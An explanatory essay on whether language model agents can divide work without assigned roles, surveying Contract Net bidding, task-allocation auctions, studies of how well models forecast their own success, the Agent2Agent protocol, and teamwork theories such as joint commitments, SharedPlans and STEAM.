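# Can language model agents divide labor without explicit role assignment?

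## What dividing labor requires

A language model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop with tools and a memory so that it can work on a task over many steps instead of answering once. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools and feeds the results back in. Several agents on one task form a group, or "multi-agent system". They may send each other messages, work in the same files, or have no contact at all. A group divides labor when its agents do different parts of a task, the parts cover the whole, and the results fit together. Often a person, a program or another agent tells each agent which part to do, which is called explicit assignment. How far a group can get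 without explicit assignment is an old question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as going without it.

Research on how artificial agents can divide labor goes back at least to June 1980, when 22 researchers met for the first workshop on distributed AI. Davis (1980), in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*, asked how to keep a collection of fairly autonomous problem solvers from working at cross purposes. One proposal at the meeting was Contract Net, in which agents bid for tasks. The field then developed communication standards, negotiation methods and theories of teamwork, and Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, warns that builders of language model agents risk reinventing them. Teams of language models arrived in 2023 with CAMEL, in which two models play assigned roles and work through a task by talking to each other. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025),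 in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe how MetaGPT and ChatDev also gave their agents fixed profiles. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anthropic's research product was coordinating several copies of one model, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy ran agents in parallel on one task. Looser groups followed in 2026. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, recounts how the software company Cursor had swarms of agents write the database program SQLite from scratch, and Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a product whose agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board.

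### Four jobs

If three agents have to extend a recipe-organizing program, and its owner asks for a search function, a shopping list and better printing, the request is already divided into pieces. If the owner had asked for "something my family will use", somebody would first have to do the splitting, which means deciding what the pieces are. The next step is allocation, in which each feature needs an agent, and preferably only one.

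Agents also have the separate job of respecting dependencies that none of them can see from inside its own part. For example, the program stores every recipe as one block of text, but a shopping list needs separate ingredients with amounts, so the agent working on the shopping list changes the storage format. The agent working on search has meanwhile written code for the old format, and that code stops working even though neither agent made a mistake in its own feature. The last job is to merge the three sets of changes and check that the program still runs.

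This list differs a little from the classic one. In 1980, Davis and Reid Smith, the designers of Contract Net, listed decomposition, distribution, solution and synthesis, and Durfee's *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* uses nearly the same four steps. An agent could solve a part alone, but a group must also keep the parts from conflicting. Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* defines coordination in these terms, as "managing dependencies between activities". It covers activities that compete for one resource, activities that must happen at the same time, and activities that use another activity's output. It also treats task assignment as a case of sharing a scarce resource, the workers' time. Ways to allocate that time include first come, first served, bidding and a manager's decision.

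Some of the jobs can be trivial. Durfee notes that an overloaded agent may start with a bundle of separate tasks, so nothing needs splitting. Some results don't need joining. Allocation can also affect splitting, because if no agent can do a certain piece, the remedy may be to split the task differently. Durfee assumes that agents want to cooperate, but points out that this doesn't guarantee a competent result.

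In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by dozens of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. A platform solved this with a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements beneath it. Agents handled dependencies by querying the graph for pieces that were ready to work on. Each proof sat in its own file and compiled separately, which made the pieces easier to join. In a later run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform. They claimed tasks through a shared database, and a grader checked their submissions to the common code. The agents also depended on hardware. While they shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because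 memory, disk or processor capacity ran out.

### What "without assignment" can mean

Anthropic organized the 1,000-agent team as one lead and 999 helpers, and told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts. It gave no other guidance on how to organize. The helpers therefore still had explicit assignments, though these came from another agent.

"Without assignment" can mean that agents lack any of at least four things. The agents on the recipe program may have no role labels such as "tester" or "designer" but still receive their features from a coordinator, an agent or program that splits the task and gives out the parts. They may have no coordinator and settle the split by talking. They may have no communication, so that none of them learns what the others are doing. Or they may have no protocol, meaning no fixed rules about who may act or send which message, and when. Removing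 one of these does not remove the others, so asking whether agents can divide labor without assignment is asking four questions, which may have different answers.

There are signs that language model agents divide labor without assigned roles. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) calls assigning fixed roles in advance an "anti-pattern", since a language model can switch from architect to analyst without any loss. Yet in the same paper, the arrangement with near-total autonomy had the worst quality score, 0.503, while agents under a sequential protocol reached 0.724 in a pilot and 0.875 in a group of 16. These results favor protocols over role labels. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues studied agents that each served a different user, a harder case because the users' wishes can conflict. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated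 priorities together improved results. When they placed group food orders, a simple rule that no agent could order before reading its messages helped. The agents seem to have lacked a coordinator in the budget task and a piece of protocol in the food task. More generally, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as efficient when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but prone to stumble when they meet as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

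Every known mechanism for dividing work drops some of the four supports and leans on the rest:

| Mechanism | Role labels | Coordinator | Communication | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding for announced tasks | not needed | one per task, the agent that announces it | messages | strict |
| Joint commitments and shared plans | optional | not needed | messages | rules for making and dropping promises |
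| Shared workspace | not needed | not needed | through files or a board | often a rule for claiming work |
| Copies of one model left to differ by themselves | none | none | little or none | none |
| Agreement in conversation | none | none | free messages | loose, perhaps turn-taking |
| Learned conventions | none | none | little at the time | none written; habit stands in for it |
| Assigned roles | yes | often | messages | often a working order |

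### Ten agents, ten tasks

Why not let everybody just pick something? Suppose the splitting is finished and has produced ten separate tasks. Ten agents each take one, at random, with no contact. One agent misses a given task with probability 0.9, and all ten miss it with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35. Over ten tasks that makes

10 × 0.9^10 ≈ 3.5 tasks undone on average.

If ten agents each pick one of ten features independently and at random, the chance that they cover all ten is 10!/10^10, about 0.04%, or roughly once in 2,750 attempts. With three agents and three features, the chance is higher but still only 6 in 27.

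If all ten agents run the same model on the same instructions and all conclude that search matters most, nine tasks go undone. Picking tasks uniformly at random covers more of them on average, and it is the best the agents can do if they all follow the same procedure and can't communicate. If each agent picks a task with probability p, the group covers that task with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. This rises more slowly as p grows, so favoring one task loses more coverage of the others than it gains. Increasing the number of agents and tasks together doesn't solve the problem. With n agents and n tasks, the undone share approaches 1/e, or about 37%, so a thousand agents would leave about 368 of a thousand tasks undone. Adding agents without adding tasks does help, but covering all ten tasks by random picks takes 29 agents on average.

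If the agents choose in turn and see the earlier choices, no task goes undone. This requires an order, which is a small protocol, and a view of what others have taken, which is a small amount of communication. It doesn't require labels or a coordinator. The agents do need symmetry breaking, the process by which agents that start out identical come to act differently. Almost anything can break the symmetry, including a number, a queue, or a timestamp on a claim. Durfee calls allocation trivial when the agents are identical, which is true if one agent hands out the tasks. Without that agent, allocation is difficult because the agents are identical. Experiments are needed to find out how similarly copies of a language model choose.

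The sum deals with allocation only. Agents that choose in perfect order can still change the storage format under one another's feet.

### Reliable and overseeable

A division of labor is reliable if, run after run, it covers the work, avoids duplication and produces a working whole, and if the group outperforms a single agent with the same budget. Enthusiasts tend to skip the last condition. Ten agents usually produce far more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than one agent does, and a single model often does better when it can think longer. If a group wins with ten times the budget, the extra tokens alone may explain the result.

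Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five group designs equal allowances of thinking tokens, on questions that require chaining several facts. The single agent came out best, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where no system reasoned usefully. They also offer a reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in view, and M the messages that a group passes along instead. The agents make M out of C, so M cannot carry more information about Y than C does:

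I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

A summary can lose information but cannot add any. The inequality holds, but it gives the single agent an advantage only if that agent makes full use of C, and actual models perform worse as their context fills up.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a long task as a series of steps, each likelier to fail as the agent's context grows. A fresh agent starts with a nearly empty context, but every handover loses some information. Splitting the task helps once the failures avoided outweigh the losses at the handovers. With the paper's illustrative figures for reconciling a ledger, a single agent fails about 1% of steps at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model on such a task and predicted that a chain of agents taking five steps each would overtake the single agent at ten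 steps. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tested nothing shorter, so the crossing point remains a prediction. Each agent took the next five steps and left a note for its successor, so none had to work out who did what.

Results vary widely across a broader range of tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. Groups with a coordinator did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits well into separate parts. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every group design did worse than a single agent, by up to 70%. The study also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent gets about 45% of tasks right.

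Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in simulated customer service and found no support for it. Their three-agent team did worse than one agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain, and tied in the other. With no budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the tokens. The team's design probably explains some of this result. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that a second agent operated, and about three quarters of the planner's orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. But a single agent cannot neglect this kind of dependency, because it plans and operates the tools itself. The team also had assigned roles, so a group without them must meet the same standard with less help.

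A group can also be fairly compared with a single agent on elapsed time instead of at equal token use. If all 1,000 agents in the Fermat run were busy throughout, one agent at the same pace would have needed more than three years, and somebody in a hurry might gladly pay for the waste. But speed gained by adding machines is weak evidence that the agents divided the work well. A single success is weak evidence too, since even the random pickers get it right once in 2,750 attempts. Small variations in one agent's output also cascade through a group, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, so results vary more between runs than a lone model's do.

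The other test is whether the group is overseeable, meaning that people can tell who is doing what, find the source of a fault, and change the course of the work. If a new storage format breaks the recipe program's search after the merge, the program's owner has to find that cause, identify the agent that introduced the format, and work out how to get that agent to adapt it before the others build on it. Agents that choose in turn from a visible list leave a record that helps with this, whereas agents that each settle privately on a part leave none, even if the parts fit perfectly. So a group can be reliable without being overseeable. It can also be unreliable when its work is easy to see, for example if a public board shows three agents writing the same search function.

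## Handing out tasks by announcement, bid and award

Agents that choose in turn from a visible list leave no task undone, but a task may still go to an agent that is bad at it. Contract Net addresses this by having agents bid. Smith designed it in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) for networks of computers with no shared memory and no central controller. An agent with a task needs to find an idle agent suited to the task, while idle agents are looking for work. Smith called this the connection problem and solved it with an exchange of messages modeled on contract negotiation.

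### From announcement to report

Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicles. One agent has plenty of processing power but no sensors, so it announces the task of collecting signals in its area and becomes the task's manager. The announcement briefly describes the task so that other agents can compare it with others on offer. An eligibility rule keeps unsuitable agents from answering by requiring bidders to have a sensor and be in area A. A bid specification lists what each bid must contain, here the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The announcement also sets a deadline.

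Each eligible agent ranks the announcement against the others it has received. Sensor agents favor nearby managers, so they wait until just before the deadline to bid, in case a nearer manager makes an announcement. The manager then ranks the bids. It can make the award early if a good enough bid arrives, and it can choose several bidders, because it needs different types of sensor spread over the whole area. In Smith's sample messages, the bidder offers three sensors and the manager takes two. The chosen bidder, now called the contractor, sends interim reports if the manager requires them and a final report when it finishes. The manager can also terminate the contract, which ends any subcontracts.

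A contractor may subcontract by splitting its task and announcing the pieces, which it then manages while still working for the original manager. "Manager" and "contractor" are positions within a single contract, and an agent often holds both at once in different contracts. In the recipe program, the agent that wins the shopping list might announce the job of converting old recipes to the new format, and award it to the agent that gave it the shopping list. So no agent has a role when the work starts, although every task has a coordinator. The protocol sets explicit, strict and detailed rules for allocation and reporting, but the programmer has to write the procedures for splitting and merging.

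Much of Smith's design deals with cases where the simple exchange doesn't work. If no bids arrive, the manager can't tell whether the other agents are busy, ineligible or uninterested. It can repeat the announcement and require an immediate answer giving one of these reasons. It can then wait, relax the eligibility rule or do the task itself. When nearly every agent is busy, idle ones can advertise themselves instead. A manager that already knows which agent it wants can skip the bidding and send a "directed contract", which the receiver may refuse with a reason. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. Bids are binding, so an agent with several bids outstanding may win more than one contract and have to queue them. Smith accepted this because letting agents refuse awards would have taken more messages.

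The protocol can divide tasks among identical agents because the order in which their bids arrive breaks ties. By default, Smith's simulation gave a task to the bidder that needed the least extra information, or to the first of them to bid if several were tied. Only idle agents could bid, so the next task would go to another copy.

### The cost of awarding one task at a time

Bids in Contract Net describe an agent's abilities and don't name a price. Later systems often reduced each bid to a single number and gave the task to the best one. Suppose that two agents must take one task each, at these costs:

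| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 10 |

If task 1 is announced first, A wins it with a bid of 1. Only B is left for task 2, at 10, so the total is 11. If A had taken task 2 and B task 1, the total would have been 4. Each task went to the lowest bidder available, but A's bid was lower than B's by only 1 on task 1, and would have been lower by 8 on task 2. A manager that looks at one task at a time can't compare those differences. Announcing task 2 first would have produced the best allocation, so the result depends on the order of the announcements. The loss also has no upper limit. If B had bid 1,000 for task 2, the total would have been 1,001 instead of 4.

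Prices can solve this. Suppose task 1 pays 3 and task 2 pays 6. A would gain 2 from task 1 and 4 from task 2, so it prefers task 2. B would gain 1 from task 1 and lose 4 on task 2, so it prefers task 1. Neither agent needs to know the other's costs. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) describes auctions that adjust prices until no two robots want the same task, at which point the allocation is the best possible one.

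Their taxonomy sorts allocation problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether tasks are assigned only for the present or also scheduled for later. The example with A and B is the simplest kind, with one task per robot, one robot per task and no schedule. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, solves such problems exactly, and Gerkey and Matarić's version took less than a second for 300 robots and 300 tasks on a computer of the time. Once tasks need several robots, or robots need schedules, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case.

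Gerkey and Matarić also compared six well-known systems, which their designers had described in very different terms. Nearly all used some form of greedy assignment, which picks the best available pair of robot and task, then the best remaining pair, and so on. If all the tasks are known at the start, this achieves at least half of the best possible total utility, because each greedy choice can block at most two pairs from the best allocation, one with the same robot and one with the same task, and neither is worth more than the chosen pair. The bound applies to utility, meaning value minus cost, so it doesn't contradict the example. If each task is worth 12, the greedy allocation yields 11 + 2 = 13 and the best one yields 10 + 10 = 20.

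For tasks that arrive one at a time and can't be reassigned, Gerkey and Matarić say the greedy rule achieves at least one third of the best possible total, but this guarantee needs some restriction on the utilities, for example that they behave like distances. Without one, suppose the first task is worth 1 with A and 0.9 with B, and the second is worth 1,000 with A and nothing with B. The greedy rule gives the first task to A, which leaves only B for the second, and gets 1 out of a possible 1,000.9. The rule may do much better in practice, and Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that it does.

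If one machine can collect all the bids, it might as well solve the simple assignment problem exactly, an approach recommended for systems of up to about 200 robots. A better reason for bidding is that agents may have private information about their fitness for a task.

### Separable tasks and honest bids

An agent can only bid sensibly on a task if the work involved doesn't depend much on what the other agents do. Smith considered Contract Net best suited to "relatively independent subtasks". A manager can handle known dependencies by listing the tasks that must come first and holding back an announcement until they are complete. But nobody on the recipe program had listed the storage format as a dependency of search. The agent that bid on search could not have allowed for the extra work from a change it didn't know about.

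Gerkey and Matarić likewise assume independent tasks. They note that combining dependent tasks into one large task only moves the difficulty to estimating how well a team would perform it. The later *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* covers tasks with interrelated utilities and constraints.

Bidding also relies on honesty. Smith's agents were parts of one system and had nothing to gain from exaggerating, but agents that belong to different companies may have reason to exaggerate to win work. One remedy is a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid as payment. If an agent bids below its true cost, the only extra contracts it wins are ones that lose money. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) points out that if language model agents are exact clones, the two lowest bids are expected to be equal,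 so the winner makes no profit and has no reason to take part. The paper's experiments therefore use agents with different running costs and prompts, which was enough to keep profits positive. *Shapley-Coop* has self-interested agents negotiate and then share the reward according to each one's estimated contribution. This improved collaboration in two games and a simulated software project.

An honest agent can still misjudge its own abilities. A sensor agent could list its sensors, but a language model's skills are harder to describe. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that these skills are often qualitative and probabilistic, which makes offers hard to compare. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) adds that Contract Net has no thorough way to verify a bidder's capabilities. A manager therefore depends heavily on each model's estimate of its own chances of success.

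### How well models judge their own chances

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested this directly. They gave six models from 2025 a set of 93 real software issues and asked for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt, and for the number of tokens this would take. They then turned the answers into bids. If a contractor receives a payment only when it succeeds, and pays a $2 penalty when it fails, it breaks even at a payment of

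b = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is its chance of success. Each model bid alone against a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. If its bid was below the limit, it won the contract and the limit became its payment.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
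| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions. This is because the formula sets lower bids for models that forecast a higher chance of success. Ignoring token costs, a model that forecasts a 93% chance bids about 15 cents, which is below the random limit 85% of the time. A model that forecasts less than a two-thirds chance bids more than a dollar and can never win. Some of the low forecasts may be due to the forecasting prompt, which specified only "one attempt", whereas the models did the actual work with test feedback and several rounds of revision.

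Gemini's overconfidence paid off because these tasks were fairly easy for all six models. On harder tasks, it would lose money. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had just finished its tasks estimated its success rate at 77%, but the actual rate was 22%. A bidder with those rates in Fradkin and Krishnan's auction would lose more than a dollar on an average contract.

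Average confidence matters, but a good bidder also has to predict which tasks it will fail. Only the two Claude models forecast better than a constant guess of the average success rate. Forecasts of token use were even worse. Gemini forecast about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence in every model they tested on 1,140 short Python tasks, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. They then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that a model could solve about half, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting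 too many and roughly broke even. All the models made approximately rational decisions given their own estimates, so the losses came mainly from the estimates. Experience within one long task often didn't improve the estimates, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through software issues.

Five of Fradkin and Krishnan's six models predicted less success than they had, while all of Barkan and colleagues' models predicted more, so a manager can't apply the same discount to every bid. Exaggeration would matter little for choosing among bidders if they all exaggerated equally. But in *Blind Spots* (2026), where models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting, the strong open model GLM-5.2 was too optimistic by 13 percentage points and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. If small models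 overestimate their chances most, an auction will tend to give them work they can't do.

Feedback on past performance helps somewhat. When Fradkin and Krishnan put a summary of each model's results on other tasks into the prompt, the average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But the profit lost compared with perfect foresight barely changed, falling from 24 to 23 cents per task. A model can learn from the summary that it usually succeeds, but it can't learn whether it will succeed on a particular task.

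Several recent designs therefore rely less on the bidder's own estimate. *Agora* (2026) adjusts each agent's stated confidence before computing a bid from it, and subtracts a penalty for cost and delay. It needs a separate query for every eligible pair of agent and task, so ten agents and ten tasks take up to 100 queries before any work begins. In *IEMAS* (2026), the platform predicts the agents' performance before running the auction. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents submit plans as bids, and a jury of all the agents, including the bidder, helps score them. The task goes to the agent with the best balance of estimated value and cost.

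These systems still hold auctions, but a central program now makes many of the judgments that bidders used to make, so the program is more like a coordinator. Choosing the right model can also gain little. On 50 of Fradkin and Krishnan's tasks, the best single model solved 37, and always picking the right model would have solved 42. An auction among such similar models could add at most those five tasks, and the bidding adds cost. An auction can help more when agents differ in their tools, private data or cost.

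### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the best-known current protocol for passing work between agents. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the first stable version dates from March 2026, that more than 150 organizations support the protocol, and that it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* standardizes four kinds of object. An agent card is a public file that describes an agent, its skills, its address and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. Messages carry instructions and questions, and artifacts are the results. A task can have one of nine states: submitted, working, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, waiting for input, waiting for authentication, and a placeholder for unknown. "Rejected" means that the agent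 has decided, at the start or later, not to do the task. The specification also defines operations for sending messages, following a task's progress and asking an agent to cancel a task.

None of these operations announces a task to a group, collects bids or makes an award, and the protocol has no rule for choosing which agent gets a task. The client, the program or agent requesting the work, can choose by any method.

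| Contract Net | A2A |
|---|---|
| Announcement to many agents | no counterpart |
| Eligibility rule | no counterpart; the client can compare agent cards |
| Bid | no counterpart |
| Award | the client sends a message to the agent it has chosen |
| Refusal of a directed contract | "rejected" state |
| Interim and final reports | status updates and artifacts |
| Termination | cancel request, which may fail |

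A2A thus covers roughly the case that Smith called a directed contract, where the manager already knows which agent it wants. Developers can add announcement and bidding themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes code in which a manager sends an announcement with a ten-second deadline to every candidate agent, and each one replies with its estimated time, confidence and resource needs. The manager must first find the candidates, but according to the 2025 version of the A2A Project's *agent discovery* page, the protocol defines no standard interface for the registries where clients might look up agents.

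Without bids, the choice depends largely on the agent cards. Ghumare compares the example requests on a card to "product copy" and notes that a routing agent reads the listed skills to decide whether to send work. A card is a weaker guide than a bid, because the agent's owner writes it before anyone has seen the task. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists validating agent cards at scale as an open problem.

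They also point to a drawback of A2A's decision to keep agents opaque, which hides an agent's plan and tools from its clients. Companies can cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but faults become harder to trace and blame harder to assign. In Contract Net, each manager can at least identify its own contractors, so investigators could trace a fault from one contract to the next. An A2A client may receive notice that a task has failed without any record of which other agents its contractor brought in.

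## Joint commitments and shared plans

A division of labor that suits every agent at the start can fail once work is under way. Suppose the agent building the shopping list has promised to convert the family's old recipes to its new storage format, and the search agent is waiting for the converted files. The first agent then finds that half the old recipes are photographs of handwritten cards. It decides that the conversion is impossible and returns to the shopping list without telling the search agent, which keeps waiting. In Contract Net, a manager would eventually notice that the final report had not arrived, but neither of these agents manages the other.

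### The duty to inform

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) asks what distinguishes a team from agents who merely coordinate. It contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules without being a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows how a convoy can fail even if each driver intends to do their part and both know this. Suppose driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home. If A realizes that A doesn't know where B lives, the goal is impossible and A can speed off. Even if the drivers are considerate, A may see B pull over with engine trouble and conclude that B now knows the way. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

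The proposed remedy is a joint persistent goal. Let p be the goal, for example that all the old recipes are in the new format, and let q be the reason for pursuing it. A team has a joint persistent goal if it meets three conditions:

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true. "Mutually" means that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
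3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or pointless (because q no longer holds), they mutually believe that each of them has p as a "weak goal".

An agent can have a weak goal in two ways. Either it believes p is still to be done and wants it done, or it has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or pointless and has committed to making this known to the whole team. The agent with the photographed recipes may therefore stop converting at once, but it still has to tell the search agent.

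A simpler definition, requiring every member to keep wanting p until all agree that it is finished, would fail as soon as one member privately discovered that p was impossible, because a rational agent drops a goal it believes to be impossible. Ending the commitment as soon as the members' beliefs diverge would be no better, because any doubt about a partner would then dissolve the team. Levesque and colleagues prove that under their definition each member also has an individual commitment to p, which it can't drop merely because it suspects that a partner has done so. They add that this explains why contracts specify deliverables, since a party has to show the other that it has done the work.

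The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief. On an unreliable channel, a sender doesn't know that its message has arrived until it gets an acknowledgment, and the sender of the acknowledgment then has the same problem. Partners can partly address this by including a deadline in the reason q. The search agent would then stop waiting at the deadline, though it still wouldn't know what had happened.

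### Partial plans and intentions that a partner succeed

Two agents can share a goal and still undo each other's work if they pursue it by different methods. The SharedPlans theory in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) therefore requires a group to agree on a "recipe", a set of steps that together accomplish the task. In the paper's example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Each needs an individual plan for their own dish, and the pair needs a shared plan for the dessert. Kate needs to believe that Dan has a workable way to make lasagna, but she doesn't need to know the details. In a larger group, any subgroup could have its own shared plan for a step.

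The theory allows plans to be partial. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or the two may not have settled who will do a step. While nobody has taken on a step, every member intends that somebody do it, which gives each a reason to volunteer or to persuade someone else. If a member turns out to be unable to do its part, Grosz and Kraus let the plan revert to a less complete state so the group can revise it. The group can also contract out a step, for instance by hiring somebody to make the dessert.

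The theory's other main addition is a distinction between intending to do something and intending that something happen. For example, Dan intends to make lasagna and also intends that Kate's appetizer succeed. If both dishes need the same pan, he has a reason to warn her or change his own plan. The theory builds this attitude from the intentions and beliefs of individuals, so it doesn't have to assume a group mind.

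Such intentions address the kind of dependency that broke the recipe program's search function. An agent that intended its partner's search function to work would have a reason to announce a change of storage format, even though nobody had assigned it that job. But it would also have to realize that search depended on the format, and it could have the intention without realizing this.

### STEAM

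Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, turned these theories into working code after a series of failures. The project's agents piloted simulated attack helicopters for military training, using hand-written coordination plans for particular situations. These plans worked for two or three helicopters. In larger exercises in 1995 and 1996, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another case, only the scout survived, and it waited for the others. A commander once flew home alone and left its company at the battle position. The developers could write a new plan for each failure, but only after seeing it.

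Tambe's system, STEAM, replaced these special cases with 283 general rules. A team has to establish a joint commitment before it starts a team activity. A leader proposes the activity and the other members confirm. Each agent records its own beliefs about the world separately from what the team mutually believes. If an agent's own beliefs include a fact that ends a team activity and the team's mutual beliefs don't, a rule gives the agent the goal of telling the others.

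The designers also declare how the members' parts relate. An activity may need every part or only one of them, and one part may depend on another. If STEAM infers that an activity can no longer succeed because a necessary part is missing, the team begins repair as a new joint activity. Agents look for a member that could fill the gap and rule out any whose current duties are critical. The substitute announces the change and drops its old duties. In one of the earlier failures, the orders named no scout, so everyone waited. Under STEAM, the leader of a suitable subteam volunteered its members. When no substitute existed, the company at least recognized the failure and flew home.

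This is a limited form of self-chosen role, because people had already defined the roles and the possible subteams, and members that disagreed with the leader's choice of activity had to accept it. Tambe left leaderless negotiation to future work.

### When a message is worth its cost

Constant reporting would satisfy the duty to inform, but messages use up bandwidth and can be dangerous in hostile territory. STEAM therefore weighs each one. Suppose that ending an activity properly is worth B to the team and a message costs C. The others lack the information with probability τ, and if they do, the resulting confusion costs M. Sending the message yields B − C, while silence yields B − τM on average. The agent should send it if

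τ × M > C.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the search agent doesn't know the conversion was abandoned, and that it would waste an hour if it didn't know. Not telling it would then waste 18 minutes on average, so a message that takes two minutes of the agents' time is worth sending. STEAM used only rough values of low, medium and high. In good visibility, its pilots didn't announce that they had reached a waypoint, because the others could see it. But they announced enemy tanks, which the others had probably seen too, because a mistake would have serious consequences. An agent that was unsure whether a goal was lost could send a weaker message warning that the goal was under threat.

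Tambe compared a team using this selective policy with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that seldom did. In six variants of the attack mission, the selective and cautious teams succeeded every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages and could no longer run in real time with more than six helicopters. The reckless team got stranded. In a second simulation, with transport helicopters and escorts, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, but not when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

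All 283 of STEAM's rules carried over to the transport simulation, which had teams of up to 16. In simulated robot soccer, the team could reuse only 38% of them, because players often couldn't tell when a teammate's pass had failed. The soccer team easily beat the winner of a 1996 preliminary competition, but had not yet played in the first full tournament when Tambe wrote. The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises, and expert pilots reviewed them favorably. Almost all of the old failures disappeared in test runs, but Tambe had designed the rules with those failures in mind. The measurements compared communication policies, so they don't show how much STEAM improved on the hand-written plans overall.

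### Exchanging plans instead

Partial global planning, developed by Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser, coordinates agents without a joint goal. Their agents interpreted data from a network of sensors and could send one another their goals and plans. A designated agent looked for plans that served a common purpose and combined them into a "partial global plan", partial because it might cover only some of the agents. For example, if two agents were tracking the same vehicle through neighboring areas, the combined plan could specify when the first should send its results to the second. Agents revised these plans as circumstances changed.

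This method can reveal a conflict that no agent has promised to look out for. Comparing the plans of the shopping-list and search agents might have revealed the clash over the storage format, if both plans had mentioned the format. Tambe objects that partial global planning doesn't use the responsibilities that come with teamwork, and argues that modeling them would make it more flexible. But Tambe concedes that STEAM doesn't account for some of the coordination that partial global planning provides.

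### What a message commits its sender to

Teams also need an agreed meaning for messages such as "I'll convert the recipes", especially if different companies built the agents. KQML, a language for such messages, came out of a US defense research program launched around 1990. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which began issuing standards in 1996, produced a successor, FIPA ACL. Both languages drew on speech act theory, which Botti explains is the study of how people use words to perform actions. Each message carries a label for the action it performs, such as telling or requesting.

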